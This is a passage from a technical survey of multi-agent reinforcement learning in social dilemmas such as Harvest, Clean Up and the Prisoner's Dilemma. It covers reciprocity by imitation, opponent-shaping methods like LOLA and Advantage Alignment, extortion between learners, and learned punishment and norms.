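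### Three tests in Clean Up

The direct evidence that reciprocity caused the gains comes from Clean Up, where groups with either type of imitator cleaned and earned far more than selfish groups. The innovator periodically went to clean the river, and several imitators joined in.

Eccles and colleagues measured influence by training a graph network to predict what each agent would do next. A graph network is a neural network that represents agents and objects as linked points. The strength of the link from one agent to another indicates how much knowing about the first helps to predict what the second will do. The table gives the average strengths.

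| Group | Innovator on imitator | Imitator on innovator | Imitator on imitator | Selfish agent on selfish agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish agents only | – | – | – | 0.27 |
| Imitators with hand-written measure | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.28 | – |
| Imitators with niceness network | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.22 | – |

The innovator influenced the imitators more than they influenced it or one another. With the niceness network, however, its influence score was 0.35, not far above the 0.27 for selfish agents. The measure is also based on prediction, so imitators that merely followed the innovator around would score well. A more direct test would be to stop all learning, make the innovator quit cleaning halfway through an episode, and see whether the imitators quit too.

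In the second test, Eccles and colleagues removed parts of the imitator. Copying the innovator's policy without matching its niceness did no better than acting selfishly. Matching niceness without the correction term produced cooperation in only some runs. Cooperation therefore depended on the niceness reward, with the correction term needed to produce it reliably.

The third test is the most informative about the selfish agent. Eccles and colleagues took an innovator that had learned to clean beside four imitators, put several copies of it in a group without imitators, and let them keep learning. Cleaning and total reward soon fell as the copies returned to free-riding. The innovator had learned to clean because doing so increased its own reward when imitators were present.

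Nobody ran these three tests in Harvest. The Harvest results fit the same explanation, but they show only a better outcome for the stock and the group.

### One leader and many followers

An imitator is built with the goal of matching the innovator's behaviour. It learns what helps and harms it, and how to behave as nicely or as badly as the innovator when doing so takes many steps. The innovator learns restraint entirely from its own rewards. These experiments therefore show that reciprocators can teach a selfish agent to hold back, but not that selfish agents become reciprocators.

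Reciprocity works much better when there is only one innovator, the selfish agent whom the others imitate. Suppose five herdsmen share Hardin's pasture, and an extra animal brings its owner 1 but causes damage of c, split equally among all five. If the other four copy the owner, his decision to add an animal adds five, and he gets 1 − 5c/5 = 1 − c. He loses whenever an extra animal would harm the group, so his interest matches the group's. With two selfish herdsmen and three who follow the average of the two, one man's decision adds only 2.5 animals. He gets 1 − c/2, so he still gains by overgrazing when c is between 1 and 2.

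The matching reward also gives imitators no preference for restraint, since equally greedy agents match each other perfectly. A group of only imitators would need some other reason to show restraint in the first place. Eccles and colleagues propose training several imitators together as an extension. They expect the resulting behaviour to look more like conformity, and think it might be a better model of people in public goods games.

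In Coins, both types of imitator did better than selfish agents but worse than amTFT. *The Imitation Game* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019), a shorter account of the same work, attributes the gap with amTFT to less clear reciprocity. An agent that switches between full cooperation and full defection gives its partner an unmistakable signal, while an imitator adjusts by degrees. However, amTFT needs a usable model of the game and one clear cooperative policy, and Clean Up has many equally good policies that differ in who cleans and who eats. Eccles, Hughes and colleagues left open how to make reciprocity both clear and workable in complicated games.

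### Later two-player designs

Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, built a "Reciprocator" that keeps a running balance, B, of how its partner has treated it. Like the niceness network, it estimates how much one agent's action raises or lowers the other's expected return, compared with the acting agent's usual behaviour. B rises when the partner helps, falls when the partner harms, and moves back toward zero as the Reciprocator returns the treatment. The Reciprocator's extra reward is B multiplied by its influence on the partner.

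Suppose the partner's actions have left the Reciprocator 2 worse off, so the balance B is −2. An action that leaves the partner 1.5 worse off then earns the Reciprocator an extra reward of (−2) × (−1.5) = 3 and brings the balance to −0.5. An action that leaves the partner 1 better off would instead earn −2. Unlike an imitator, the Reciprocator has a direct incentive to make its partner better or worse off, and this incentive shrinks as the balance approaches zero.

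In one form of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two selfish learners averaged −1.98 each, whereas a selfish learner paired with a Reciprocator averaged −1.06, the same as two Reciprocators playing each other. In Coins, the Reciprocators' selfish partners learned to pick up mainly coins of their own colour. This cooperation did not always last. When Zhou and colleagues trained the agents on sampled games, the selfish partner became predictably cooperative, and the Reciprocator stopped counting its cooperation as a favour. The Reciprocator then began to exploit the partner, the partner defected more, and the cycle started again. Any measure that treats a partner's usual behaviour as neutral has this weakness.

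Zhou and colleagues did not test the design in a commons, and they let every agent see the full state of the game and everyone's actions and rewards. They point out that reciprocity is easy in Coins because agents can often tell from the current positions what a partner has just done, whereas they cannot tell this from a stripped patch in Harvest.

Morri and colleagues' agent does not use the partner's rewards. It learns to predict how the partner will respond to each of its actions, then uses its own Q-function with the roles reversed to estimate what the outcome is worth to the partner. Adding that estimate to its own expected return gives a cooperative policy, and subtracting it gives a hostile one. The agent learns both policies during play. At each step, it compares the partner's action with what its own cooperative policy would have done in the partner's place, and adds any shortfall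 in value to a running score that cannot fall below zero. When the score passes a threshold, the agent plays the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps, then returns to the cooperative one.

Switching was essential in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A version that always cooperated earned 0.7 per round beside a selfish PPO learner, which earned 3.7. With switching, the pair's joint reward rose to 5.99 out of a possible 6, even when both agents were learning from scratch. Two PPO learners had a joint reward of 2.

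In a small two-player version of Clean Up, however, the switching agent did no better than the one that always cooperated. Joint reward was 14 for two PPO learners, 16 with the switching agent and 18 with the cooperative one, although the last two figures overlap given the variation between the five runs. The selfish partner removed somewhat more dirt when paired with the switching agent, which fired its beam far more often. Morri and colleagues conclude that retaliation helps less when the main difficulty is coordinating who cleans and who picks apples. While agents in that game are punishing, the cleaning may go undone.

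### Partners who cannot repay in kind

The niceness network works only if the imitator and the innovator have the same actions, see the same things in the same situation and face the same payoffs. Otherwise, the imitator can't use its estimates of how the innovator's actions affect it to judge how its own actions affect others. Even in Coins, Eccles and colleagues had to swap the colours in the innovator's view to make the two positions equivalent. Morri and colleagues relax the payoff condition slightly. Their method succeeded in the Prisoner's Dilemma when the two players had different payoffs, as long as both ranked the outcomes in the same order.

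Many shared resources put users in unequal positions. A farmer at the top of an irrigation canal can take water from one further down, who cannot take it back. Le Gléau, Lemlouma and colleagues (2022), in *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning*, studied cases where agent A can help only B, B can help only C, and C can help only A. Ordinary tit-for-tat fails in these cases because no agent can repay the one that helped it.

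Their alternative tracks which agents could help which others and which are currently doing so, and uses this to decide how much to cooperate with each other agent. They tested it in a game with four agents, each in its own room, where an agent loses 1 point by collecting a coin of another agent's colour but the owner of that colour gains 2. Their agents did better than selfish ones but still had trouble working out who was cooperating with whom, even though they could see the whole grid and every action and had policies trained in advance for the different patterns of cooperation.

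Unequal positions also make it harder to define fair treatment. If one user needs more water or has more land, an equal split and a split in proportion to need are both defensible. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) describes how agents trained separately on different standards of fairness can fail to coordinate when they interact. Reciprocity could make such a disagreement worse, since each agent might treat a share that is fair by the other's standard as excessive and retaliate.

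## Agents that learn reciprocity by anticipating how others adapt

A selfish agent could learn to reciprocate without any built-in rule or extra reward if it learned that its own conditional behaviour changes what its partner does. Ordinary learning rarely leads to this, so since 2017 researchers have changed the learning process itself, using methods called opponent shaping. An "opponent" here is any other agent, including a potential partner. In repeated two-player games, several of these methods produce something close to tit-for-tat, but the best result in Harvest looks more like defending a territory.

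### What an ordinary update leaves out

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of two agents' policies, and V₁(θ₁, θ₂) agent 1's expected return. An ordinary learner, which this literature calls a naive learner, changes θ₁ in the direction that raises V₁ while treating θ₂ as fixed, even though the partner is about to update θ₂ in a direction that depends on how agent 1 behaves.

The cost of the omission is easy to see in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, use a version in which two cooperators get −1 each and two defectors −2 each, while a lone defector gets 0 and its partner −3. Cooperating therefore always costs an agent 1 and gives its partner 2. Suppose agent 1 cooperates with probability p after its partner has cooperated and with probability q after its partner has defected, while the partner cooperates with probability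 y in every round. Over a long game, and ignoring discounting, their average rewards are

V₁ = −2 + 2y − [q + (p − q)y]

V₂ = −2 + 2[q + (p − q)y] − y.

With y fixed, V₁ changes at the rate −y as p rises and −(1 − y) as q rises. Neither rate is ever positive, so a naive learner lowers p and q until it never cooperates. But V₂ changes at the rate 2(p − q) − 1 as y rises, so the partner would learn to cooperate if p exceeded q by more than a half. The naive learner's updates don't account for this incentive, and they remove it by driving p and q to zero.

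### Adding the partner's next update

Foerster and colleagues' method, known as LOLA, has agent 1 maximise the return it would get after the partner's next update, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). It assumes that the partner is a naive learner taking a step of size η, so that Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂, where ∇₂ means the slope with respect to θ₂. For a small step,

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ∇₂V₁.

Agent 1 then needs the slope of this expression with respect to θ₁. Foerster and colleagues count only the effect of θ₁ on the partner's step in the last term, which gives

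∇₁V₁ + η(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂.

The ordinary update is ∇₁V₁. The new term is a product of ∇₂V₁, which measures how much agent 1 gains when its partner's policy shifts, and ∇₁∇₂V₂, which measures how agent 1's policy alters the direction in which the partner learns. This term moves agent 1 toward policies that lead its partner to learn behavior that benefits agent 1.

In the example, V₁ rises at the rate 2 − (p − q) as y rises. A small increase in p raises the partner's incentive to cooperate by twice as much, and a small increase in q lowers it by twice as much. The new term therefore adds 2η(2 − (p − q)) to the slope for p and subtracts the same amount from the slope for q. This pushes agent 1 towards answering cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, as tit-for-tat does. If p, q and y all start at 0.5, the ordinary slopes are both −0.5 and the new term contributes +4η and −4η,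 so p begins to rise only if η is above 0.125.

Pairs of LOLA agents averaged a reward of −1.06 per round over 50 training runs with exact slopes, while pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98. Foerster and colleagues put the probability of tit-for-tat at 81 per cent for the LOLA agents and 21 per cent for the naive learners. But the naive learners' average reward was almost exactly that of permanent defection, so the rewards are a more reliable guide to how the agents behaved. LOLA pairs averaged −1.17 when they had to estimate the slopes from sampled games.

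A selfish agent also has a reason to adopt LOLA. In a separate comparison, switching from naive learning to LOLA raised an agent's reward from −1.99 to −1.28 if its partner was naive, and from −1.54 to −1.04 if its partner already used LOLA. The reward does not include fairness or the partner's welfare, but the designers do supply the knowledge that the partner is learning and how it learns.

### Why LOLA was hard to scale

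LOLA's formula uses the partner's weights, but in most settings an agent sees only the partner's behaviour. In the Coins game, Foerster and colleagues tested a version that estimates the partner's policy from its moves. About 60 per cent of the coins these agents collected were their own colour, compared with about 80 per cent for agents given the true weights and 50 per cent for indiscriminate collecting. Observation alone cannot recover the exact weights, because many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour.

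The assumed learning rule is also unrealistic for larger agents. Zhou and colleagues note that modern training programs give each weight its own step size and replay old experience, so the partner's real update may look little like the one LOLA assumes. Two LOLA agents also misjudge each other, because each treats the other as a naive learner. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant" because each agent assumes it can shape its partner without having to adapt to being shaped. Later methods either correct the assumed update or learn from repeated play how a partner's policy changes. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), which applies opponent shaping to language models, makes the same distinction.

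### Multiplying two advantages

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, do without the imagined update. They build on *LOQA* (2024), a method that assumes the partner favours actions with high Q-values. Those values depend partly on what agent 1 does afterwards, so agent 1 can encourage the partner's helpful actions by benefiting it afterwards and discourage harmful ones by not doing so.

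An action's advantage, as before, is how much better it is than what the agent expected from the situation. Duque and colleagues replace agent 1's advantage at step t with

A′(t) = A₁(t) + βγ [Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k)] A₂(t),

where the sum runs over all earlier steps k, β sets the weight of the new term and γ is the discount factor. The bracket records how well things have gone for agent 1, with older steps counting less. A₂(t) is the partner's advantage from what the two agents do now. The sign of their product determines whether the new term makes agent 1's current action more or less probable:

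| Agent 1's past advantages | Partner's advantage now | Effect on agent 1's action |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | More probable |
| Positive | Negative | Less probable |
| Negative | Positive | Less probable |
| Negative | Negative | More probable |

Suppose β is 1, γ is 0.99 and the bracket stands at 3. An action that costs agent 1 one point and gives its partner two then has a modified advantage of −1 + 0.99 × 3 × 2 = 4.94, so training reinforces it. With the bracket at −3, the same action scores −6.94. Agent 1 learns to do favours after a good run and to withhold them after a bad one. (In their own program, Duque and colleagues use roughly the plain average of past advantages in place of the fading sum, because it worked better.)

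The new term exists only during training, so the finished policy needs a memory to respond differently to good and bad treatment. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents with such a memory learned a policy close to tit-for-tat. In a bargaining game, agents trained with PPO on the sum of both rewards did well with one another, but selfish agents exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with one another and resisted exploitation by an agent that always demanded the maximum.

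Duque and colleagues prove that the new term does not disturb any Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of policies from which neither agent gains by deviating alone. They present this as a guarantee of stability. But permanent mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium, so the method has to steer agents away from it before they settle there.

The formula also doesn't distinguish which agent was responsible for agent 1's gains and losses, because agent 1's past advantages reflect only whether it has fared well or badly. For larger groups, Duque and colleagues replace A₂(t) with the sum of all the other agents' advantages. If one of six neighbours raids agent 1's patch, the new term then discourages agent 1 from actions that benefit the six as a whole, including the five that took no part.

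### Guarding a bush

Duque and colleagues tested the method on the open map of Commons Harvest, which has seven agents and six patches. In training, five copies of the current policy played with two earlier versions of it. The evaluation followed Melting Pot's protocol, with five trained agents facing two bots that over-harvest. Scores are scaled so that a random agent scores 0 and an "exploiter" baseline trained for a billion steps scores 1. Advantage Alignment agents averaged 1.63 each over the two test scenarios, compared with 0.94 for PPO agents and 0.39 for PPO agents trained on summed rewards.

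Those scores come from the best of ten training runs, evaluated 100 times, as in an earlier Melting Pot contest. The hundred evaluations measure that agent's performance precisely, but not that of a typical run. If the quality of runs followed a bell curve, the best of ten would on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Selecting the best PPO run as well makes the comparison fairer, but still favours whichever method varies more between runs.

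The score also depends heavily on β, and the agents' behaviour changes with it. At β = 0.5, most runs produced agents that ate apples as fast as they could. At β = 1, the setting that gave the score of 1.63, the agents guarded bushes by firing at any other agent that came near, and harvested those bushes with moderate restraint. At β = 2, most runs produced agents that moved round the map on regular paths and ate only some of the apples on each bush.

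They mainly exclude other agents. A guard fires at any agent that approaches, whether or not that agent has over-harvested, and spares some apples inside its own bush. The lone armed agent in the original Harvest experiment did much the same without opponent shaping. The rotating agents come closer to voluntary restraint and also use space well. They had the highest group return of the three, but greedy agents exploited them and they did poorly in the evaluation.

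A method that produces tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma did not visibly produce it here. Duque and colleagues describe these policies from watching games, and the two bots are greedy in every test, so a conditional response could have gone unnoticed. Replacing the bots with restrained visitors would test whether the guards stop firing.

### Extortion

An agent that can anticipate its partner's learning can gain more from an unequal bargain than from a fair one. Take the earlier example and add 2 to every payoff, so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 each and mutual defection 0. Suppose agent 1 never cooperates after its partner defects, so q = 0. A partner that always cooperates gets 2p − 1 per round and one that always defects gets 0, so a naive learner will learn to cooperate if p is above a half. Agent 1 then gets 2 − p per round. Tit-for-tat, with p = 1, gives both agents 1. With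 p = 0.6, agent 1 gets 1.4 and its partner gets 0.2.

This is a simple form of extortion, in which one agent makes cooperation its partner's best reply but keeps most of the gain. Zhou and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma tournament contains a clear case. Model-free opponent shaping (M-FOS) learns how to steer its partner by practising on many of the partner's complete training runs. With the original payoffs, it averaged −0.65 against a naive learner, while the learner averaged −1.88, hardly better than permanent defection.

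Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, explain how extortion can nevertheless lead to cooperation. Their method treats a series of games as one long episode. Naive partners update their policies after each round of games, while the learning-aware agent remembers the whole series and updates only at the end. Its total reward reflects the effects of its partners' learning, so an ordinary policy gradient can credit an early action for a later change in a partner's behavior. The agent doesn't need to know its partners' weights or learning rules.

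A naive partner learns from a batch of B games played in parallel, so a single action shifts the partner's update by only about 1/B. But that shift affects all B games that follow. Meulemans and colleagues therefore credit each action with the average later return across the batch, and sum these contributions over the batch instead of averaging them. Without this correction, agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma went back to defecting.

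Learning-aware agents extorted naive learners. When two agents that had learned extortion met, each rewarded the other's cooperation, and both became more cooperative until little extortion was left. But groups made up only of learning-aware agents never escaped mutual defection. They needed some naive learners, because an agent discovers by playing with them that its conduct can change a partner's policy.

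Meulemans and colleagues use the same idea to explain why LOLA works. Each LOLA agent predicts its partner's updates as if the partner were a naive learner, although the partner is also a shaper. When two selfish LOLA agents look only one or a few updates ahead, the predicted partner still resembles the real one, and the pair learns to cooperate. When they look many updates ahead, the predicted partner differs greatly from the real one, and both agents try to extort each other and end up with low rewards.

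They also tested a small two-player version of Clean Up. Two learning-aware agents earned more than agents trained with earlier methods, fired at each other less and shared the cleaning more evenly. When one of them played with a naive learner, it shaped the naive learner into doing more of the cleaning. This was unfair, but the naive learner still earned more than it did alongside agents trained with the other methods. In a commons, the same arrangement would mean a healthy stock with one agent doing most of the holding back.

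Zhou and colleagues' Reciprocator steers its partner's expected returns much as Advantage Alignment does, but avoids most of this unfairness. In the tournament, it averaged −1.03 against a naive learner, which earned almost as much. M-FOS gained slightly at its expense, scoring −0.98 to the Reciprocator's −1.06. Zhou and colleagues worry that agents with more computing power will exploit simpler ones, but their remedy requires the designer to build in the motive to reciprocate, a step LOLA was meant to make unnecessary.

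### Working out who the partner is during a game

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) obtain cooperation with no special learning rule. Each agent plays half its games against another learner and half against a fixed strategy drawn at random. A fixed strategy sets the probability of cooperating in the opening round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Games last 100 rounds. The agent's network reads the whole history so far, but the agent isn't told whom it is facing.

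Under these conditions, agents learned to cooperate with each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even when they trained with a standard actor-critic method. They learned to defect if they trained only with each other, or if they were told at the start of each game which strategy or kind of agent they were facing. Cooperation therefore required uncertainty about the partner, which forced agents to work out its policy from its moves.

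Weis and colleagues examined the process in stages to see why. An agent that had trained only against fixed strategies learned to identify its partner early in a game and switch to the best reply. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned to extort it by exploiting its readiness to adapt. When two of these extorting agents trained together, they became cooperative. Meulemans and colleagues had found the same path to cooperation, but here the adaptation that makes a partner worth influencing happens within a single game rather than between updates.

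This meets the requirement that a response come soon enough for the partner to learn from it, but it is less clear that it meets the definition of reciprocity. Defecting is the best reply both to a partner that always cooperates and to one that always defects. An agent that always gave the best reply would therefore score close to zero on Baker's test, which compares how often an agent defects against those two partners. Such an agent cooperates with partners that would punish it for defecting and takes advantage of those that would not. The finished agents cooperate with each other, but they might still take advantage of a partner that cannot retaliate.

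### When plain Q-learners learn to reciprocate

Independent Q-learners that can see the previous round sometimes reciprocate with no shaping at all, as Geng and colleagues' agents did by learning win-stay, lose-shift (cooperate only if both players' last moves matched). Let T be the reward for defecting against a cooperator, R the reward for mutual cooperation and P the reward for mutual defection. Defecting once against a partner who follows this strategy gains T − R now and loses R − P in the next round, when both defect. After that, both return to cooperation. The strategy can therefore last only if

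γ > (T − R)/(R − P).

This route to cooperation requires a discount factor above a half with the payoffs of 4, 3 and 1 used by Leibo and colleagues. With Foerster and colleagues' payoffs of 0, −1 and −2, the discount factor would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. Their finding that naive learners defect therefore comes from a game where this route is unavailable, although other conditional strategies remain possible.

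*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) proves that Q-learners can move from permanent defection to win-stay, lose-shift. ("Collude" reflects the concern that pricing programs might learn to keep prices high.) The agents start with optimistic estimates of what cooperation would bring. Mutual defection keeps bringing less than they estimated, so the estimate for defecting falls below the one for cooperating, and they try cooperation. At first they defect again right after cooperating and return to mutual defection. The estimate for defecting after cooperation then falls too, and they continue to cooperate.

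The proof assumes that both players use the same table of estimates, so they always change strategy together. Two separate learners may change at different times, so the first to try cooperation may meet a defector. However, Bertrand and colleagues observed the same outcome with deep Q-learning.

Critics have also argued that the cooperation found in many studies of pricing programs is an artefact of letting random exploration die away. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, keep exploration constant and give each agent its own table of estimated action values. The agents therefore never settle, and the outcome is measured by the share of time they spend in each pair of strategies. A pair is fragile when the best action is only slightly better than the alternative, because a run of chance results can make the alternative look better.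 Meylahn and Schäfer compare this margin under win-stay, lose-shift with the margin under permanent defection. The comparison predicts well which of the two will dominate in simulations, and cooperation dominates for some payoffs and settings.

Geng and colleagues also let agents choose between whole strategies, each defined by a pair of probabilities like p and q above. The agents started from a random mixture, then moved to permanent defection, then to tit-for-tat, and then to a more forgiving version of tit-for-tat. They ended up cycling between strategies, and cooperation stayed close to complete throughout the cycle.

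None of these games has a stock that a round of mutual defection could destroy.

### Others' rewards and larger groups

Advantage Alignment requires the other agents' rewards during training, because it estimates A₂(t) from them. Outside a simulation, this requirement is as much of an obstacle as it was for inequity aversion. The methods of Meulemans and Weis and their colleagues work without this information in two-player games, but it may be harder to replace in Harvest. Mohamed and colleagues studied agents that have social preferences and do no shaping. When they doubled the training time for agents with a memory and a limited view, those that estimated the others' rewards barely improved, while one type that saw the true rewards kept improving.

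The number of players is a more basic limit, since almost all the clear evidence of learned reciprocity comes from pairs. Suppose an agent that cooperates gives up 1 unit of reward, and the other players share 2 units equally. With two players, a tit-for-tat partner returns the full 2. With seven, suppose a single reciprocator matches the average behaviour of the other six. When one agent starts cooperating, the reciprocator becomes one sixth more cooperative, and the agent receives a sixth of the resulting benefit. That is 2/36, or about 0.06, in return for the 1 it gave up. Even a learner that anticipated its partners' adaptation perfectly could therefore have almost no influence over any of them.

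Shaping can still improve outcomes in somewhat larger groups. In *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026) applied Advantage Alignment to a simulated economy, by default with five companies and three investors, where companies can spend money to reduce a shared climate risk. The agents ended with more total wealth than PPO agents. But the simulation's original settings created hardly any dilemma, so the researchers had to make each unit of spending 70 times as effective to produce one. The gain in total wealth also doesn't show that any company made its spending depend on what the others spent.

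Reputation offers one way around the dilution. In Geng and colleagues' model, members of a large population meet in pairs and see a partner's reputation with probability s. Helping only those in good standing is stable if γs exceeds the ratio of the cost of helping to its benefit. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2, reputations must be visible more than half the time. But these agents can refuse help to a particular individual, whereas a harvester needs another means of singling out an offender, such as a fine or a time-out.

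## Punishment, social norms and contracts among learning agents

A fine or a time-out affects only the agent it targets, so a harvester can respond to a greedy neighbour without taking more apples and hurting everyone. Self-interested learners seldom use fines or time-outs this way. When agents did learn to punish selectively, their designers had usually rewarded them for punishing accurately or for having a good reputation. Contracts can replace punishment only if something enforces them.

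### Why punishers are scarce

Punishing lowers the punisher's own reward, while everyone shares the benefit. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, discuss this as the second-order free-rider problem, in which each agent does best by leaving the punishing to others, and cooperation can break down if they all do. With the fine that Hughes and colleagues used in Harvest, the punisher loses 1 and the target loses 50. If fining a neighbour saved regrowth worth four apples, shared equally among five agents, the punisher would gain 0.8 of an apple, less than the 1 it lost.

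If the regrowth were worth twenty apples, the shooter's share would be four, and punishing would in principle gain it more than it lost. But an independent learner credits an action only with rewards that follow in the same episode, and the target's habits change mostly between episodes, through training. The shooter therefore learns that punishing loses it reward, without learning about the later benefit.

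Targets also struggle to learn from punishment, because agents fire at random early in training and a fine is as likely to follow restraint as greed. Fines deter overharvesting only if taking more apples makes a fine more likely. If eating an extra apple raises the chance of a 50-point fine by more than 2 percentage points, the expected loss is greater than the value of the apple. If the chance is 30 per cent whether or not the agent eats the apple, the agent loses many points to fines but learns nothing from them about harvesting.

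Agents may also stop shooting before their targets learn anything from being hit. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), trained populations in a berry-collecting game where hitting another agent normally took 20 points from the shooter and 35 from the target. Unprovoked hits declined fastest in the populations that had no rules about what to eat, where hitting another agent never earned the shooter a reward.

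A group could punish those who fail to punish, but then it would also need to punish those who neglect that duty, and so on. Alternatively, punishers could earn a good reputation that gets them better partners. Dasgupta and Musolesi studied combinations of punishment, reputation and partner choice among agents that share no depletable stock. Third-party punishment led to more cooperation than direct punishment by an offender's own partner, but populations that relied on direct punishment earned significantly more total reward.

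### What fines and time-outs teach

Agents learn to use time-outs and fines for different reasons. In the work of Perolat and colleagues, agents learned to use time-outs because these left more apples for the shooter. That gives an agent reason to fire at any other agent nearby, even one that harvests carefully. A fine doesn't benefit the shooter, so agents keep firing only if they have some other motive, such as the envy term described earlier. Wei and colleagues used the same 50-point fine as Hughes and colleagues, in both Harvest and Clean Up.

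Agents also learn different things from time-outs and fines. An agent in a time-out loses whatever it would have collected in 25 steps. If it collects one apple every ten steps, it loses 2.5 apples, so eating an extra apple is worthwhile unless it raises the chance of a time-out by at least 40 percentage points. On a nearly bare map, where taking one more apple does the most harm, the agent loses almost nothing in a time-out because there is little to collect. A fine of 50 stays the same however many apples are left.

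A fine is therefore the better deterrent when apples are scarce, but it works only if the shooters are accurate, and the fine itself does not make them accurate.

### Telling punishment from the removal of rivals

*Gossip Agents* introduces a measure called punishment accuracy for a version of Harvest in which agents have reputations between −1 and 1. Punishment accuracy is the share of all hits that land on agents with a negative reputation.

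The result is hard to interpret without knowing how common bad reputations are. If seven out of ten agents have one, an agent that fires at random will score about 0.7. If only two have one, it will score about 0.2, and a score of 0.5 would be good evidence that the agent was targeting those with bad reputations.

A more informative test compares the chance that an agent within range gets hit after recently over-harvesting with the chance after holding back. The comparison should match agents by distance and by the number of apples nearby, because over-harvesters spend more of their time at sparse patches, where a shooter has most to gain from removing any rival. If over-harvesters still get hit more often after matching, the agents are responding to conduct, whereas equal probabilities mean they are removing rivals regardless of conduct.

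Punishment can also become less accurate for strategic reasons. Dasgupta and Musolesi point out that when agents compete to be chosen as partners, they may punish cooperators to damage the cooperators' standing. Many studies allow agents to punish only defectors, which makes it impossible to find out whether the agents would have learned to target defectors on their own.

### Learning what the group disapproves of

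In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built agents that learn whom to punish from a public record. Whenever one agent has another in range, the record shows what the first agent saw and whether it fired. Firing counts as disapproval and not firing as approval. Each agent trains its own classifier, a network that predicts from a single image whether the group would disapprove.

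The agents also have a built-in motive to go along with the group. An agent gets a small bonus if it fires when its classifier predicts disapproval, and a penalty twice as large if it fires when the classifier predicts approval. In the main game, the bonus was 0.2 and the penalty 0.4, compared with a reward of 1 or 2 for eating a berry. Because the bonus offsets some of what an agent loses by punishing, the experiment shows how a group whose members are willing to punish can settle on what to punish, but not how selfish agents would become punishers.

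The dilemma in that game, Allelopathic Harvest, is about contributing work and agreeing on a goal, not about depletion as the name might suggest. Sixteen agents eat red, green and blue berries, which grow back at 384 fixed sites, and any agent can replant a site in another colour. Berries of each colour grow faster the more of that colour there are. A map planted entirely in one colour grows berries three times as fast as a map split evenly, so everyone gains from agreeing on a colour. But half the agents get double reward for red berries and the other half for green, and every agent has an incentive to eat rather than plant.

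Agents take on the colour they last planted and may turn grey again when they eat, so grey agents are usually free-riders. A first hit freezes the target for 25 steps and marks it. A second hit while the mark lasts deducts 10 points from the target and removes it for 25 steps. Agents also have a selfish reason to fire, since a frozen rival can't reach the berries.

Over 20 training runs, groups with the classifier and the motive grew more than half their berries in a single colour on average, and earned more than groups of ordinary learners, even after subtracting the 10-point penalties. The total number of hits did not noticeably change, so Vinitsky and colleagues attribute the gain to a change in how agents used the beam. To test this, they compared the chances of being hit for agents of different colours, and found that grey agents and agents planting the second most common colour were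 more likely to be hit than agents planting the dominant one. This is close to the comparison of probabilities suggested above, but without the matching.

Ten runs of a modified Clean Up, in which agents have to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to remove, gave similar results. The number of hits rose, and the group still earned more.

Vinitsky and colleagues used the modified Clean Up to find out which parts of the design mattered:

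- When the classifiers kept learning throughout training, the group's return rose early and then fell sharply. In the main experiments, the designers had stopped the classifiers' training after 50 or 100 million steps. One possible reason this helped is that a successful norm removes its own examples: once nobody free-rides, the classifier no longer sees free-riders being hit and may forget that the group disapproves of them.
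- Agents that learned only from hits they saw themselves did better than ordinary learners but worse than agents with the full public record.
- Setting the bonus and the penalty to the same value, 0.9, reduced the group's return slightly.

Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent prefers. The classifier amplifies whatever pattern of hits appears early in training.

This method relies on an agent's colour to show what it has just been doing. In Harvest, an agent that ate the last apple of a patch looks like any other a few steps later, so designers would need another way to identify it. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier needs a visible cue such as colour, and suggest training it on short stretches of video instead.

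Agents can also learn the content of a norm without punishment. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), agents infer rules by watching experienced agents and sustain those rules as the population changes. The agents comply with whatever rules they infer, so these experiments don't show why a selfish agent would obey.

### A pointless taboo

Köster and colleagues fixed the rules in advance and studied how agents learn to enforce and obey them. Berries in their game are plentiful and regrow whatever the agents do, so there is no common-pool problem. Each berry is worth 4 points, but one colour is poisonous. Starting a hundred steps after an agent eats a poisonous berry, each berry it eats brings only 1 point. By then it has eaten many others, so it can't easily tell which one caused the drop.

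Under a taboo, an agent that eats the forbidden berry changes colour in the eyes of the others. Hitting such a marked agent still costs it 35 points, but the shooter now gains 15 instead of losing 20. If a fraction q of a shooter's hits land on marked agents, its average gain per hit is

15q − 20(1 − q) = 35q − 20,

which is positive only if q is above 4/7, or about 57 per cent. The payoffs therefore reward accuracy directly, something that neither time-outs nor ordinary fines do. The group as a whole loses 20 points with every accurate hit and 55 with every inaccurate one.

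Köster and colleagues trained 15 populations under each of two sets of rules. One set made only the poisonous berry taboo, and the other also forbade a harmless berry. Agents learned to avoid the poison under both sets of rules, because punishment came much sooner than the poison's effects, but they never learned to avoid it in a third condition with no taboos. Agents with taboos also earned more in total than those without, even after the losses from punishment.

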